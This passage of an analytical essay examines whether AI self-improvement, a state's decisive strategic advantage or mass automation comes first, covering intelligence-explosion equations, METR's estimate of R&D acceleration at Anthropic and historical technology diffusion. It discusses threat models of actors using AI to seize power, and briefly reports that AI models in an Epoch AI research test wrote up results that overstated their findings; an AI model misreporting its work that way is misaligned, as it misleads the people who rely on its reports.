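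The same could be true of AI research. Much depends on whether the hard-to-grade parts are essential, or whether AI can make enough progress on the parts that are easy to grade. A shortage of computing power could also hold research back, however good AIs were at it. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, called this his main disagreement with Kokotajlo. He gave a 10–20% chance that AI would improve its own software by many orders of magnitude on a fixed stock of chips within three years, while Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not.

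### Would AI go where it earns the most?

Erdil and Barnett's growth accounting measures economic value, but governments also care about having more power than their rivals. Even if a state with a limited supply of AI workers could raise its output most by giving them office work, it might assign them to cyberattacks, weapons design or chip design instead, because a small lead in those areas could matter more than a larger economy. These uses could therefore come before broad automation, even if broad automation is the most economically valuable use of AI.

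Barnett answers critics who stress the importance of new technology by arguing that such technology depends on much more than research. People also need infrastructure, tools and skilled labour to run experiments and put inventions to use, and broad automation would supply these. This argument is convincing for fighter jets and chip plants but less so for cyberattacks, which need few physical inputs beyond computers.

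AI companies might also keep their best systems for their own research. If the first AI workers are as expensive as Kokotajlo expects, they will be worth using mainly where salaries are high, and AI researchers are very well paid. No regulator requires a licensed human to do AI research. Mistakes also matter less in research, because one very good idea can make up for many bad ones, whereas a surgeon has to avoid errors every time.

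The online post *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* describes a possible scenario in which AI companies' most talented staff spend a year or two working on abilities that speed up research, leaving publicly available models much worse at other tasks than they could be. Teachers and fiction writers would then experience automation more suddenly than researchers did.

Erdil and Barnett expected profit to push AI companies toward agents that do standard office work, which they thought would earn more than brilliant assistants for scientists. That is plausible for what the companies sell, but a company racing to build a better model may use AI for its own research even if renting it out would earn more that year.

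### Most of the code, but not most of the jobs

By 2026 AI was writing most of the new code at some leading AI companies. *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic* (Ghosh, 2026) reports that Claude, Anthropic's model, writes more than 80% of the company's new production code. At Google, AI generated 75% of new code in April, up from 50% the previous autumn, with engineers approving the code, according to *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Anthropic Technical Expert* (Richmond, 2026) reports that Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they used to, and that Fiona Fung, who manages two of the company's product teams, thinks coding is no longer the bottleneck.

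Mass job loss has not followed, which fits what Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu expected of software. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) helps explain why. It compares firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times, using 300 million work events from 718 firms, including code changes and calendar entries. Programmers coded more productively with the tools, but the gains did not fully carry through to how much software the firms produced or how many people they employed. With AI agents, the main obstacle was code review. Reviews took longer, a larger share of changes needed revision, and reviewers left more comments.

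This is good evidence that AI can take over a job's most visible task while people keep the job. It also weakens any forecast that infers the share of jobs AI will replace directly from the share of code it writes.

In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). People still lead most of the rest, so Erdil and Barnett could yet be right that full automation of research will take much longer. But AI has taken on a substantial role in AI research before any of the large waves of job loss they predicted, so the evidence so far does not show that ordinary work is being automated first.

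Slow adoption makes mass automation less likely to come first. An AI company could use a new system in its own research within a week, while insurers, schools and government departments might take years to reorganise around it. Mass automation would come first only if either AI mastered ordinary jobs long before research and firms adopted it in the meantime, or automated research took many years to give anyone a decisive advantage.

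## Can AI speed up its own development enough to change the order?

AI companies now use AI for much of the work of improving AI. If better AI speeds up this research, and faster research produces better AI, progress could accelerate even without more chips or staff. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion. It could change the order of the three events, because AI might go from useful to powerful enough for a decisive strategic advantage in less time than most firms need to adopt it.

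In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) explain why AI could start speeding up its own development through software rather than hardware. A company can put an improved model to work on research almost immediately, but new chips take years of manufacturing and construction. They estimate that if AI could do expert-level research at today's running costs, the chips available to one leading company could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands these companies employ now.

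### The feedback loop

A huge research workforce might speed up progress only briefly, because the easiest discoveries come first. Economists use a simple equation to weigh the two effects:

growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of AI software, measured by how much research a fixed set of chips can do when running it. R is the number of researchers, human or AI. λ (lambda) is how much extra researchers help, and it is below 1 if they partly duplicate each other's work. β (beta) is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) mentions gains that AI companies can make only once, such as removing duplicated text from training data.

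If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling A also doubles R, because the same chips can do twice as much research. The growth rate becomes A^(λ−β), so progress accelerates if λ is larger than β and slows if it is smaller.

Suppose λ is 0.6, β is 0.4 and the software takes six months to double. After that doubling, the extra researchers raise the pace of progress by 52%, but harder ideas cut it by 24%. The pace ends up about 15% higher, so the next doubling takes 5.2 months. The tenth takes 1.7 months. All ten take just under three years and make the software about a thousand times better.

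Now suppose β is 0.8 and everything else is the same. Harder ideas cut the pace by 43% after each doubling, which outweighs the help from extra researchers. The next doubling takes 6.9 months, the tenth takes 21 months, and the thousandfold improvement takes ten years.

Taken literally, the equation implies that the software becomes infinitely good after 46 months in the accelerating case. That can't happen, so eventually λ must fall, β must rise, or something else must limit progress. The equation can show whether progress would start to accelerate, but not how far it would go.

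### Estimates of the ratio

Researchers usually combine the two numbers into the ratio λ/β, which must be above 1 for progress to accelerate. They estimate it from periods when both software and research effort grew steadily. In such periods, the extra researchers only made up for ideas getting harder to find, so λ/β equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli estimates that each year AI became about 2.5 times as efficient at a fixed set of tasks, while the staff of leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold. Converted to continuous growth rates, these figures give a ratio of 1.07.

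He compares this with earlier estimates from several fields:

| Field | Central estimate of λ/β | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Computer vision, one estimate | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer vision, another estimate | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| AI efficiency on fixed tasks (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. Chan and colleagues use central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9. They calculate that AI progress would become ten times as fast as it is today within about 18 months of full automation, if the ratio stayed in that range and no other bottleneck appeared.

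All these estimates rely on data mostly from years when people did nearly all the research. Tadepalli's estimate also counts only staff as research effort, although AI companies were buying many more chips for experiments at the same time. If those chips produced some of the progress, the staff produced less of it and the true ratio is lower.

Tadepalli also objects that the equation lets quantity make up for any lack of quality. It implies that a company with enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency (how much research a chip can do on tasks AI has already mastered) from capability (the share of research tasks AI can do at all). An explosion needs both to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress, and if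 only capability improves, the company has to spread the same chips over more tasks.

To measure capability, he uses the time horizons published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that AI completes with a 50% success rate. He estimates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that still needs people. In his central estimates, capability improves more than three times as fast as an explosion requires, while efficiency improves only slightly faster than required.

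Both conditions hold in 49% of his simulations. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. The pace of efficiency progress matters most. An explosion never happens in the fifth of simulations where progress is slowest, but happens in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Published estimates of that pace differ by a factor of ten.

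### Experiments need chips

The main objection to a software intelligence explosion is that researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests need chips. Tadepalli leaves those chips out of his model, which covers only the ones that run the AI researchers.

In the bottleneck formula, the gain from extra research effort depends on how well it can substitute for the chips used in experiments. Suppose the two have equal weight and the number of chips is fixed. If the elasticity of substitution is 1, doubling the pace of AI progress takes four times as much research effort, and tripling it takes nine times as much. If the elasticity is 0.7, doubling takes 5.4 times as much and tripling takes 26. At 0.5, no amount of effort can quite double the pace. Near zero, extra effort achieves almost nothing without more chips.

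*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between chips and researchers at leading AI companies. In its main model, the two replace each other easily. When the model allows for experiments that have to grow along with the largest AI models, the elasticity is close to zero, meaning that one can barely replace the other. Neither result is firm, because there was little data on research computing or wages.

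Their answers differ so much because each depends on how large a useful experiment has to be. A company might be able to run 100 experiments at once, each on 1% of its chips. If better software lets it learn the same things with half the chips per experiment, it can run 200. But if experiments have to grow along with the newest models, the company may still be able to run only 100, however many AI researchers it has.

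Chan and colleagues reply that companies can already predict some features of large models from very small ones, and that more research could improve these predictions. But they accept that small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scales, and consider the evidence mixed. Researchers with better judgement might also waste less computing power on bad ideas, though this would help less as fewer bad ideas remained.

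Training time could also be a bottleneck, because the longest runs take three months or more and adding AI researchers doesn't automatically shorten them. Companies can keep improving a model after its main training run, and more efficient training methods would let them reach a given level of capability sooner. Chan and colleagues don't know how much either approach can achieve.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

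The best evidence on whether AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic for just over eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that the company is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but they would not be surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

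Much of the published evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' are.

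METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current speedup. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, so anyone who accepts the 80% figure is mostly trusting METR's judgement. Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and METR reports that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers. METR took no payment for the work, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, and one team member declined a job offer from the company. None of this is a strong reason to distrust the findings.

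### How much faster are the researchers?

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by more than that. AI improves through both better software and more training compute. METR found no acceleration in the growth of training compute, so Cotra (2026) reasons in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that software must account for the whole speedup. If training compute used to supply a third of progress, software must now be improving 2.5 times as fast to double the total, or three times as fast if compute used to supply half.

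Cotra then accounts for experiments by treating research effort and experiment chips as equally important, with an elasticity of 1. Under this assumption, the speedup in research effort has to be the square of the speedup in software, so her range of two to three for software requires four to nine for research effort. She raises her guess to about ten because faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner. Anthropic employees informally report about 12.

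Cotra compares a tenfold speedup to living through ten days of work for every day that passes in the outside world. That would help more than giving each researcher ten assistants, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

If chips were harder to replace, with an elasticity of 0.7, making software progress two to three times as fast would take even more research effort, 5.4 to 26 times as much. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started instead from the eightfold rise in the amount of code that Anthropic's staff produce. Kwa calculates that this rise alone implies researchers became more than twice as productive, assuming the code is as good and as concise as before. Some colleagues at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

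### Another explanation for the speedup

Anthropic may instead have had a one-off speedup that OpenAI had earlier. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in November 2026 that OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024. That was when the company introduced reasoning models, which use reinforcement learning to get better at working through problems step by step. Nobody credited coding agents with the speedup at the time, because they were too weak. Anthropic's models didn't start improving about twice as fast until late 2025, and each company has sped up only once.

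Epoch AI had also linked reasoning models to a sudden jump in scores, followed by a trend two to three times as fast as before, on three of the four measures it examined. METR thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the speedup in late 2025. It attributes most of the current pace to AI, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons.

Further data could help settle this, because a single change in training methods should raise the pace of progress once and then leave a steady trend, while a feedback loop strong enough to cause an explosion should keep raising it. Public data is of limited use because companies delay releasing their newest models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz notes that a single jump could explain the data from Anthropic's public models alone, but not once its internal models are included.

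### How the AI Futures Model produces a takeoff

The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, has a computer model that forecasts AI progress as AI speeds up its own development. In each run, AI takes over some of the research, which speeds up the research and produces AI that can take over more. The runs use different input values because nobody knows the right values for many of the inputs. One important quantity is research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. The group records when each run reaches milestones such as the Superhuman AI Researcher, the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than only the world's best human ones.

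Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, applied METR's findings to this model. They estimated that AI had sped up progress to 1.7 times what it would otherwise be, which is about what you get by crediting AI with 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9. They then kept only the runs that matched this speedup in November 2026 and looked at what happened next.

The size of the speedup surprised forecasters who had published their predictions less than three months earlier. Even the most aggressive forecast, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup of at least 1.7x by November. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had also expected less, predicting a speedup of 1.15x to 1.3x for the year.

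This makes the filtered forecast hard to trust. Fewer than 40 in every 1,000 of Kokotajlo's runs would have had a speedup that large. Perhaps AI is on one of those unusually fast paths, but the model may also be wrong about how AI research works. In that case, the few runs that happen to match November's figure could be a bad guide to what follows. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error and reached no firm conclusion.

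The forecast also depends on which evidence is used to filter the model's runs. In a typical surviving run, AI already had the research taste of an average human researcher in September 2026. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speedup of 1.2 in May, the milestone came later. They tried several simple extrapolations, most of which ignored any further speedup from automation. These put the Superhuman AI Researcher roughly five to 16 months later than the filtered model did, but still by mid-2028. So their short timelines don't depend entirely on the feedback loop, although it matters a great deal for what happens afterwards.

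Davidson, who wrote the *Takeoff speeds report*, is less convinced that an explosion will follow. *Updates from METR report* (2026) separates the date when AI fully automates AI research from whether progress would then keep accelerating. METR's findings moved him strongly towards an earlier date, but only moderately towards an explosion. He thinks the strictest bottleneck views are wrong, because progress has roughly doubled in pace without a shortage of chips stopping it. The formula supports this, since with an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, software could never improve 2.5 times as fast, however much research effort AI added.

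A compute shortage could still appear later, when far more AI research effort shares the same chips. Some algorithms may also work only in very large models, so AI researchers might never find them without more training compute. Even if progress doesn't keep accelerating, Davidson expects it to become two to three times as fast once AI fully automates AI research.

These forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows down. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that, while METR was still at work, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down.

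### Can AI do research without people?

AI did badly when researchers tested whether it could make a discovery alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which models tried to invent a training method as good as one people had recently published. The models had never seen the human method, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They could run experiments costing thousands of dollars, but the best attempt achieved only 15% of the human method's gain. The models' write-ups overstated what they had found.

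This failure is compatible with METR's findings, because METR studied people working with AI. A researcher who can build an experiment in an hour instead of a day will make faster progress even if the AI produces no good ideas. METR also found that AI can't yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although some researchers reported "signs of life". Epoch AI's test also covered only one research problem.

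The growth equation lets R rise in step with A only if AI does all the research. If people still had to do a tenth of the work, and nothing else could go ahead until they finished, research could go at most ten times as fast, even if AI did the rest instantly. If people came up with the ideas and AI did everything else, progress could speed up a lot and then stall.

That limit may not last long. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's AI research and development led by Claude rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. AI may well have taken over the easiest work first, though, so the rest could take much longer.

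Even measuring progress may take human judgement. One critic of Patel argued that most of the difficulty in building general AI is turning vague goals into measures a model can't cheat. Patel replied that researchers have good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen, and could add others, such as how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. These measures would help AI improve its general ability to learn, but would be less useful for deciding which line of research to try next, which is closer to what the models got wrong in Epoch AI's test.

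### What a fast loop would do to the order

If AI sped up its own development, that would mainly shorten the time between one level of AI capability and the next. Firms would still need time to adopt each new system, and anyone seeking power would still need time to use it. Suppose AI becomes able to do most paid work in 2030 and, at the ordinary pace of progress, could give one actor a decisive advantage in 2032. If progress became ten times as fast in 2030, that gap would shrink from two years to about ten weeks.

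Whether the loop changes the order depends on how long firms and the leading actor take to put AI to use. Say firms need three years to automate most work, and the leading actor needs two years to turn its AI into a decisive advantage. Without the loop, mass automation arrives in 2033 and the decisive advantage in 2034. With the loop, the advantage comes first, in 2032. But if the leading actor needs eight years because it has to build factories and weapons, mass automation still comes first by a wide margin.

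Better AI could shorten these lags too, though probably not equally. It could quickly find weaknesses in a rival's computer networks, but a hospital would still have to retrain its staff and satisfy its regulators. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. New weapons and factories would still take time to build. Rapid AI self-improvement therefore makes an early decisive advantage more likely mainly if a state can gain one by digital means alone.

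A company whose software was improving every week would have even more reason to use its chips for its own research instead of serving customers. A few data centres might then hold the equivalent of millions of top researchers, while everyone else used a much weaker model and saw an almost normal economy.

Competitors would also find it harder to keep up. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that freely available models trail the best private ones by about four months. If the leader were moving ten times as fast, a four-month lag would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace.

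## How long did earlier technologies take to change output, work and power?

AI's effects depend on how quickly people put it to use, however fast it improves. Earlier technologies usually took decades to raise output noticeably, and sometimes longer to make most people richer. But these delays have shortened over time, and some weapons changed the balance of power within a few years of the discovery behind them.

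### Steam, electricity and computers

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but steam added almost nothing to British growth for the next 60 years. Crafts's *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2003) estimates that steam added 0.01 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker before 1800, and 0.02 points between 1800 and 1830. Its contribution peaked at 0.38 points between 1850 and 1870, more than 80 years after the patent. About two-thirds of that came from railways.

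Early steam engines were too inefficient to do more. Watt's engine burned 12.5 pounds of coal to do work for which a mid-19th-century high-pressure engine needed five pounds and an early 20th-century one needed two. In a typical Lancashire cotton mill, steam power cost as much in 1830 as it had in 1800. High-pressure engines needed better boilers, and engineers put much more effort into these engines after 1850, when the theory of heat explained why they worked so well. Even in 1870, almost half of Britain's steam power was in mines and cotton mills, and farms hardly used it.

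Electricity took about half as long. According to Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, it was first used to drive factory machinery in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began selling electric power. By 1929, electric motors provided about 78% of the capacity for driving machinery in American factories. The big productivity gains came late. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, find that total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929.

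Much of the delay came from the design of existing factories. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long metal shafts hung from the ceiling, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. The shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were running, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory. The first owners to electrify often replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts. In one Connecticut textile mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms.

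Later, owners gave each group of machines its own motor, and eventually they gave each machine one. Once they no longer needed the shafts, they could build lighter, single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order the work required. But few owners wanted to scrap a factory that still worked. Many waited until power became cheaper after about 1914 and good conditions for investment in the 1920s gave them a reason to build new plants.

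The 1920s surge also had a cause unrelated to electricity. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages rose by 50 to 70% relative to other prices. Employers responded by hiring more carefully and keeping workers for longer. David and Wright think the surge was so large because these changes in the labor market coincided with electrification, so it is an imperfect measure of how long electricity alone took to raise output.

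Paul David compared electric motors with computers in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), when many economists were wondering why computers had done so little for productivity. Robert Solow had remarked in 1987 that one could "see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Crafts thinks people expected too much. Information technology added 0.68 points a year to the growth of American output per hour between 1974 and 1990, which is more than steam ever added in Britain, and about 1.8 points a year between 1996 and 2001. American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, which makes computers look better in this comparison, but Crafts roughly estimates the effect at less than 0.2 points.

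None of these technologies produced explosive economic growth. In *The Great Inflection?* (2023), Clancy and Besiroglu debated whether AI would be different. Clancy, an economist, pointed out that American growth has stayed near 2% a year for more than a century, through electricity, modern chemistry and computers. He explained this with a simple model. Suppose machines take over 1% of the tasks involved in innovation each year, and the people who did them move to the remaining tasks. If each task also takes 1% more work every year because new ideas are harder to find, the two effects cancel out and growth stays the same. Growth speeds up only if automation becomes much faster or covers every task. So a technology could keep changing people's jobs without bringing abundance any sooner than ordinary growth would.

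### How quickly do technologies spread?

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. This average combines rich and poor countries, and it measures when a technology arrives, not when most people use it. An American company could therefore adopt a technology decades sooner, and a large effect on a country's output could come decades later.

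The lags have also been shrinking for a long time. In Comin and Hobijn's 2008 draft, a technology invented ten years later than another reached countries 4.3 years sooner after its invention, on average. The trend was about the same before and after 1950, so computers did not start it.

Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended this kind of analysis to 31 technologies, including recent digital and green ones. The average lag was 41 years, but it varied enormously:

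| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag (years) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Tractors | 1892 | 65 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Digital technologies spread fastest. Solar panels and electric cars are fairly recent inventions, but they took much longer to spread because for decades they cost too much to compete. AI may likewise spread much faster as software than as robots.

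These lags depend heavily on the date chosen for each invention. If Fink and colleagues had dated the internet from 1969, when the first computers joined the American military's ARPANET, its lag would be 20 years instead of six. AI could be dated from 1956, when the field got its name, or from 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The lag for 4G is very short partly because phone companies could add it to networks they already had.

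### The productivity J-curve

Productivity can appear to fall when firms start using an important new technology. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) attributes this to investments that official statistics mostly leave out, such as new procedures, training and management experience.

Suppose a company with 100 staff takes ten of them off their usual work for a year to reorganise the company around a new system. It pays the same wages but produces 10% less, so its measured productivity falls by 10%. The ten people have built something valuable, but statisticians don't count their work as investment. Once the new system is running, the company produces more with the same staff, and measured productivity rises faster than true productivity because the earlier investment was left out. On a graph, the fall and the later rise look like a letter J.

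Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) calculate that American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figures once they counted hidden investments related to computers and software. They infer these investments from share prices. If investors value a company at far more than it would cost to replace its buildings and equipment, some of the difference probably reflects know-how that nobody has recorded as an asset.

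This method relies on investors being roughly right. During a bubble, high share prices would look like a large stock of hidden investment, even if most of it never paid off. The J-curve is also hard to forecast with, because during the dip a technology that will eventually transform the economy can look much like a disappointing one.

Some of the dip in productivity is real. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied American manufacturers in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, using Census Bureau data from 2017 and 2021. Firms that adopted AI became less productive at first, and unfinished goods piled up while they bought robots and cut staff. Early adopters that got through this period later grew faster on average. A firm that can't afford a few bad years may sensibly wait, which slows adoption further.

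### When did people get richer?

British output per worker rose by about 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only about 12%. The economic historian Robert Allen called this "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who wrote in the 1840s about the misery of English factory workers.

Profits grew from about 17% of British output in 1770 to 31% in 1860, mostly at the expense of landowners, while labour's share hardly changed. Wages lagged partly because the things workers bought, such as food and housing, became more expensive compared with the things they made, such as cloth. If AI makes software and legal advice almost free while rent and food stay expensive, rising output could again do little for people's living standards.

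Jobs changed on a different timeline. Edmund Cartwright patented a power loom in 1785, but Britain still had about 240,000 people weaving cotton by hand in the 1820s. By 1850 there were about 40,000. Hand weavers' pay had collapsed long before most of their jobs disappeared, so anyone counting jobs would have noticed the harm long after it began.

Most of the world waited much longer for the benefits. According to the blog ChatGDP, income per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. British incomes have risen more than tenfold since 1800, so Malian incomes must have at least doubled. But most Malians still have nothing like abundance after two centuries of industrial technology.

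Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, found the same pattern more widely. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of the rest of the world in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. New technologies now reach poor countries almost as soon as they reach rich ones, but the gap in how much people use them has grown. In their model, differences in when technologies arrive and how much people use them together account for about three-quarters of the widening income gap, but the model doesn't explain why poor countries use each technology less.

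Low wages are one likely reason. ChatGDP gives the example of a robot that costs $50,000 a year to own and run. Replacing a $65,000 worker in Seattle would save $15,000 a year, but replacing a $2,000 worker in Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, would lose $48,000. If the robot's cost halved every three years, it would take about 14 years to become as cheap as the worker in Lilongwe. Employers there would also pay more to borrow, and might not have reliable electricity.

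A delay of fixed length matters more when the leading countries are growing quickly. If they grow at 2% a year, a country ten years behind has about 82% of their income. If they grow at 18%, the rate ChatGDP assumes for a fully automated economy, it has about a fifth. The gap may be even larger, because the model assumes that poor countries eventually automate as fully as rich ones. One critic of the post replied that many countries still haven't finished adopting electricity.

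Mobile phones are a more hopeful example. Fink and colleagues find that developing countries have matched or overtaken rich ones with recent mobile networks, but they count everyone within reach of a signal, even those who can't afford to use it much.

These delays matter more for abundance than for mass automation. If tasks are weighted by what people earn from them, as Davidson does, machines could take over most paid work mainly by replacing workers in rich countries. Most people live elsewhere and might not be several times richer by then.

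### Nuclear weapons and industrial power

Nuclear physics transformed war long before it did much for the economy. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, and less than seven years later the United States destroyed Hiroshima. The first nuclear power station to supply an electricity grid opened in the Soviet Union in 1954. Nuclear plants didn't produce a tenth of the world's electricity until the early 1980s, more than 40 years after the discovery.

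A few nuclear bombs were enough to change the balance of power, and the American government was willing to pay about $2 billion for them without expecting to sell anything. Electricity companies, by contrast, needed hundreds of reactors that could compete with coal for decades. This fits Kokotajlo's argument that AI too expensive for ordinary business could still be worth buying for the power it gives.

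Only a rich industrial country could have built the atomic bomb so quickly. The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak, many of them at enormous new plants in Tennessee and Washington state. Scientists in Germany had discovered fission, but Germany never came close to building a weapon. So the bomb came before nuclear power but depended on economic growth that had happened long before.

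American military power lagged the country's industrial power by decades. The United States became the world's largest manufacturer before 1900, yet its army had fewer than 200,000 soldiers in 1939. By 1945 its armed forces had about 12 million people. For most of the decades before the war, Americans could have built a much larger military but chose not to. A country with a large enough economy may therefore be only a few years away from military dominance, even if it looks weak.

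Britain is a less tidy example. Its economy was already growing faster than before 1780 when it won control of the seas in the Napoleonic Wars, but it did so with wooden sailing ships, and steam had hardly affected growth. Steam gunboats then helped it defeat China in 1842, about a decade before steam began making its largest contribution to productivity. So industrial growth came before Britain's greatest military reach, but one of the most famous industrial technologies was useful in war before its economic benefits peaked. (European states had also conquered large territories before 1700, well before the industrial revolution.)

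These cases are too few to give a reliable rule, and choosing others would change the result. Air forces flew jets years before airlines did, but railways carried goods and passengers for almost 30 years before they moved large armies. People also tend to remember the weapons that mattered most. Poison gas became widespread within months of its first large-scale use in the First World War, but neither side gained a lasting advantage from it. No state in these examples took over the world, so we can't use them to estimate how long a decisive advantage would take. A better guide may be how much equipment an actor needs before a technology gives it power, which is far less for cyberattacks than for a robot army.

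### Could AI help install itself?

Tamay Besiroglu, Clancy's opponent in the 2023 debate, expected AI to spread faster than earlier technologies, which usually automated a small part of production and required firms to make expensive changes elsewhere before they could benefit. AI might take over many tasks at once if it could do anything a person can. It could use the same email, documents and software as the person it replaces, so the firm would not have to redesign everything first.

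Replacing a steam engine with an electric motor was quick, but the largest gains came when owners redesigned the whole factory. Similarly, a company could give AI the jobs its employees do now and still miss most of the benefit, because it designed those jobs around people.

Unlike a motor, AI can help with the redesign. It could study how a company works, plan a better arrangement, write the software to connect old systems and train the staff. It could also fix its own weaknesses faster than 19th-century engineers improved boilers. These problems should therefore delay capable AI much less than they delayed steam or electricity.

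Other causes of delay would remain. Hospitals would still need approval from regulators, and factory owners would still have machines they didn't want to scrap. Data centres would need chips and electricity, and employers in poor countries would still find many workers cheaper than robots. Managers might also hesitate to let AI make decisions for which they are legally responsible, however good its advice was.

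Suppose adopting a new system takes 12 years: six for planning and software, two for training, and four for approvals and new equipment. If AI made the planning, software and training ten times faster, adoption would take 4.8 years. Even if AI did those tasks instantly, adoption would still take four years unless AI also shortened the wait for approvals and equipment.

Someone using AI to seize power could skip approvals but would still have to wait for any new equipment. They would not have to compete with cheap labour, and a government could order its agencies to cooperate.

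## How much paid work has AI taken over by late 2026, and what holds it back?

AI can already do much more paid work than people use it for. The best models often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person more than a day. Yet most American businesses don't use AI, and the jobs that may have disappeared because of it are a small share of the total.

### What can AI do?

A model's time horizon, as METR defines it, is the length of task it finishes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, measured task length by timing people with relevant expertise, mostly on software and machine learning tasks. In March 2025 the best model's time horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 the best public models had reached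 up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

The speed of this trend is more certain than the length of any one model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in several ways in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But if METR's human testers were unusually fast or slow, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon of 27 hours could really be anywhere from 12 to 62. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that in March 2026 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66. The test had few very long tasks, and METR had often guessed how long people would need for them.

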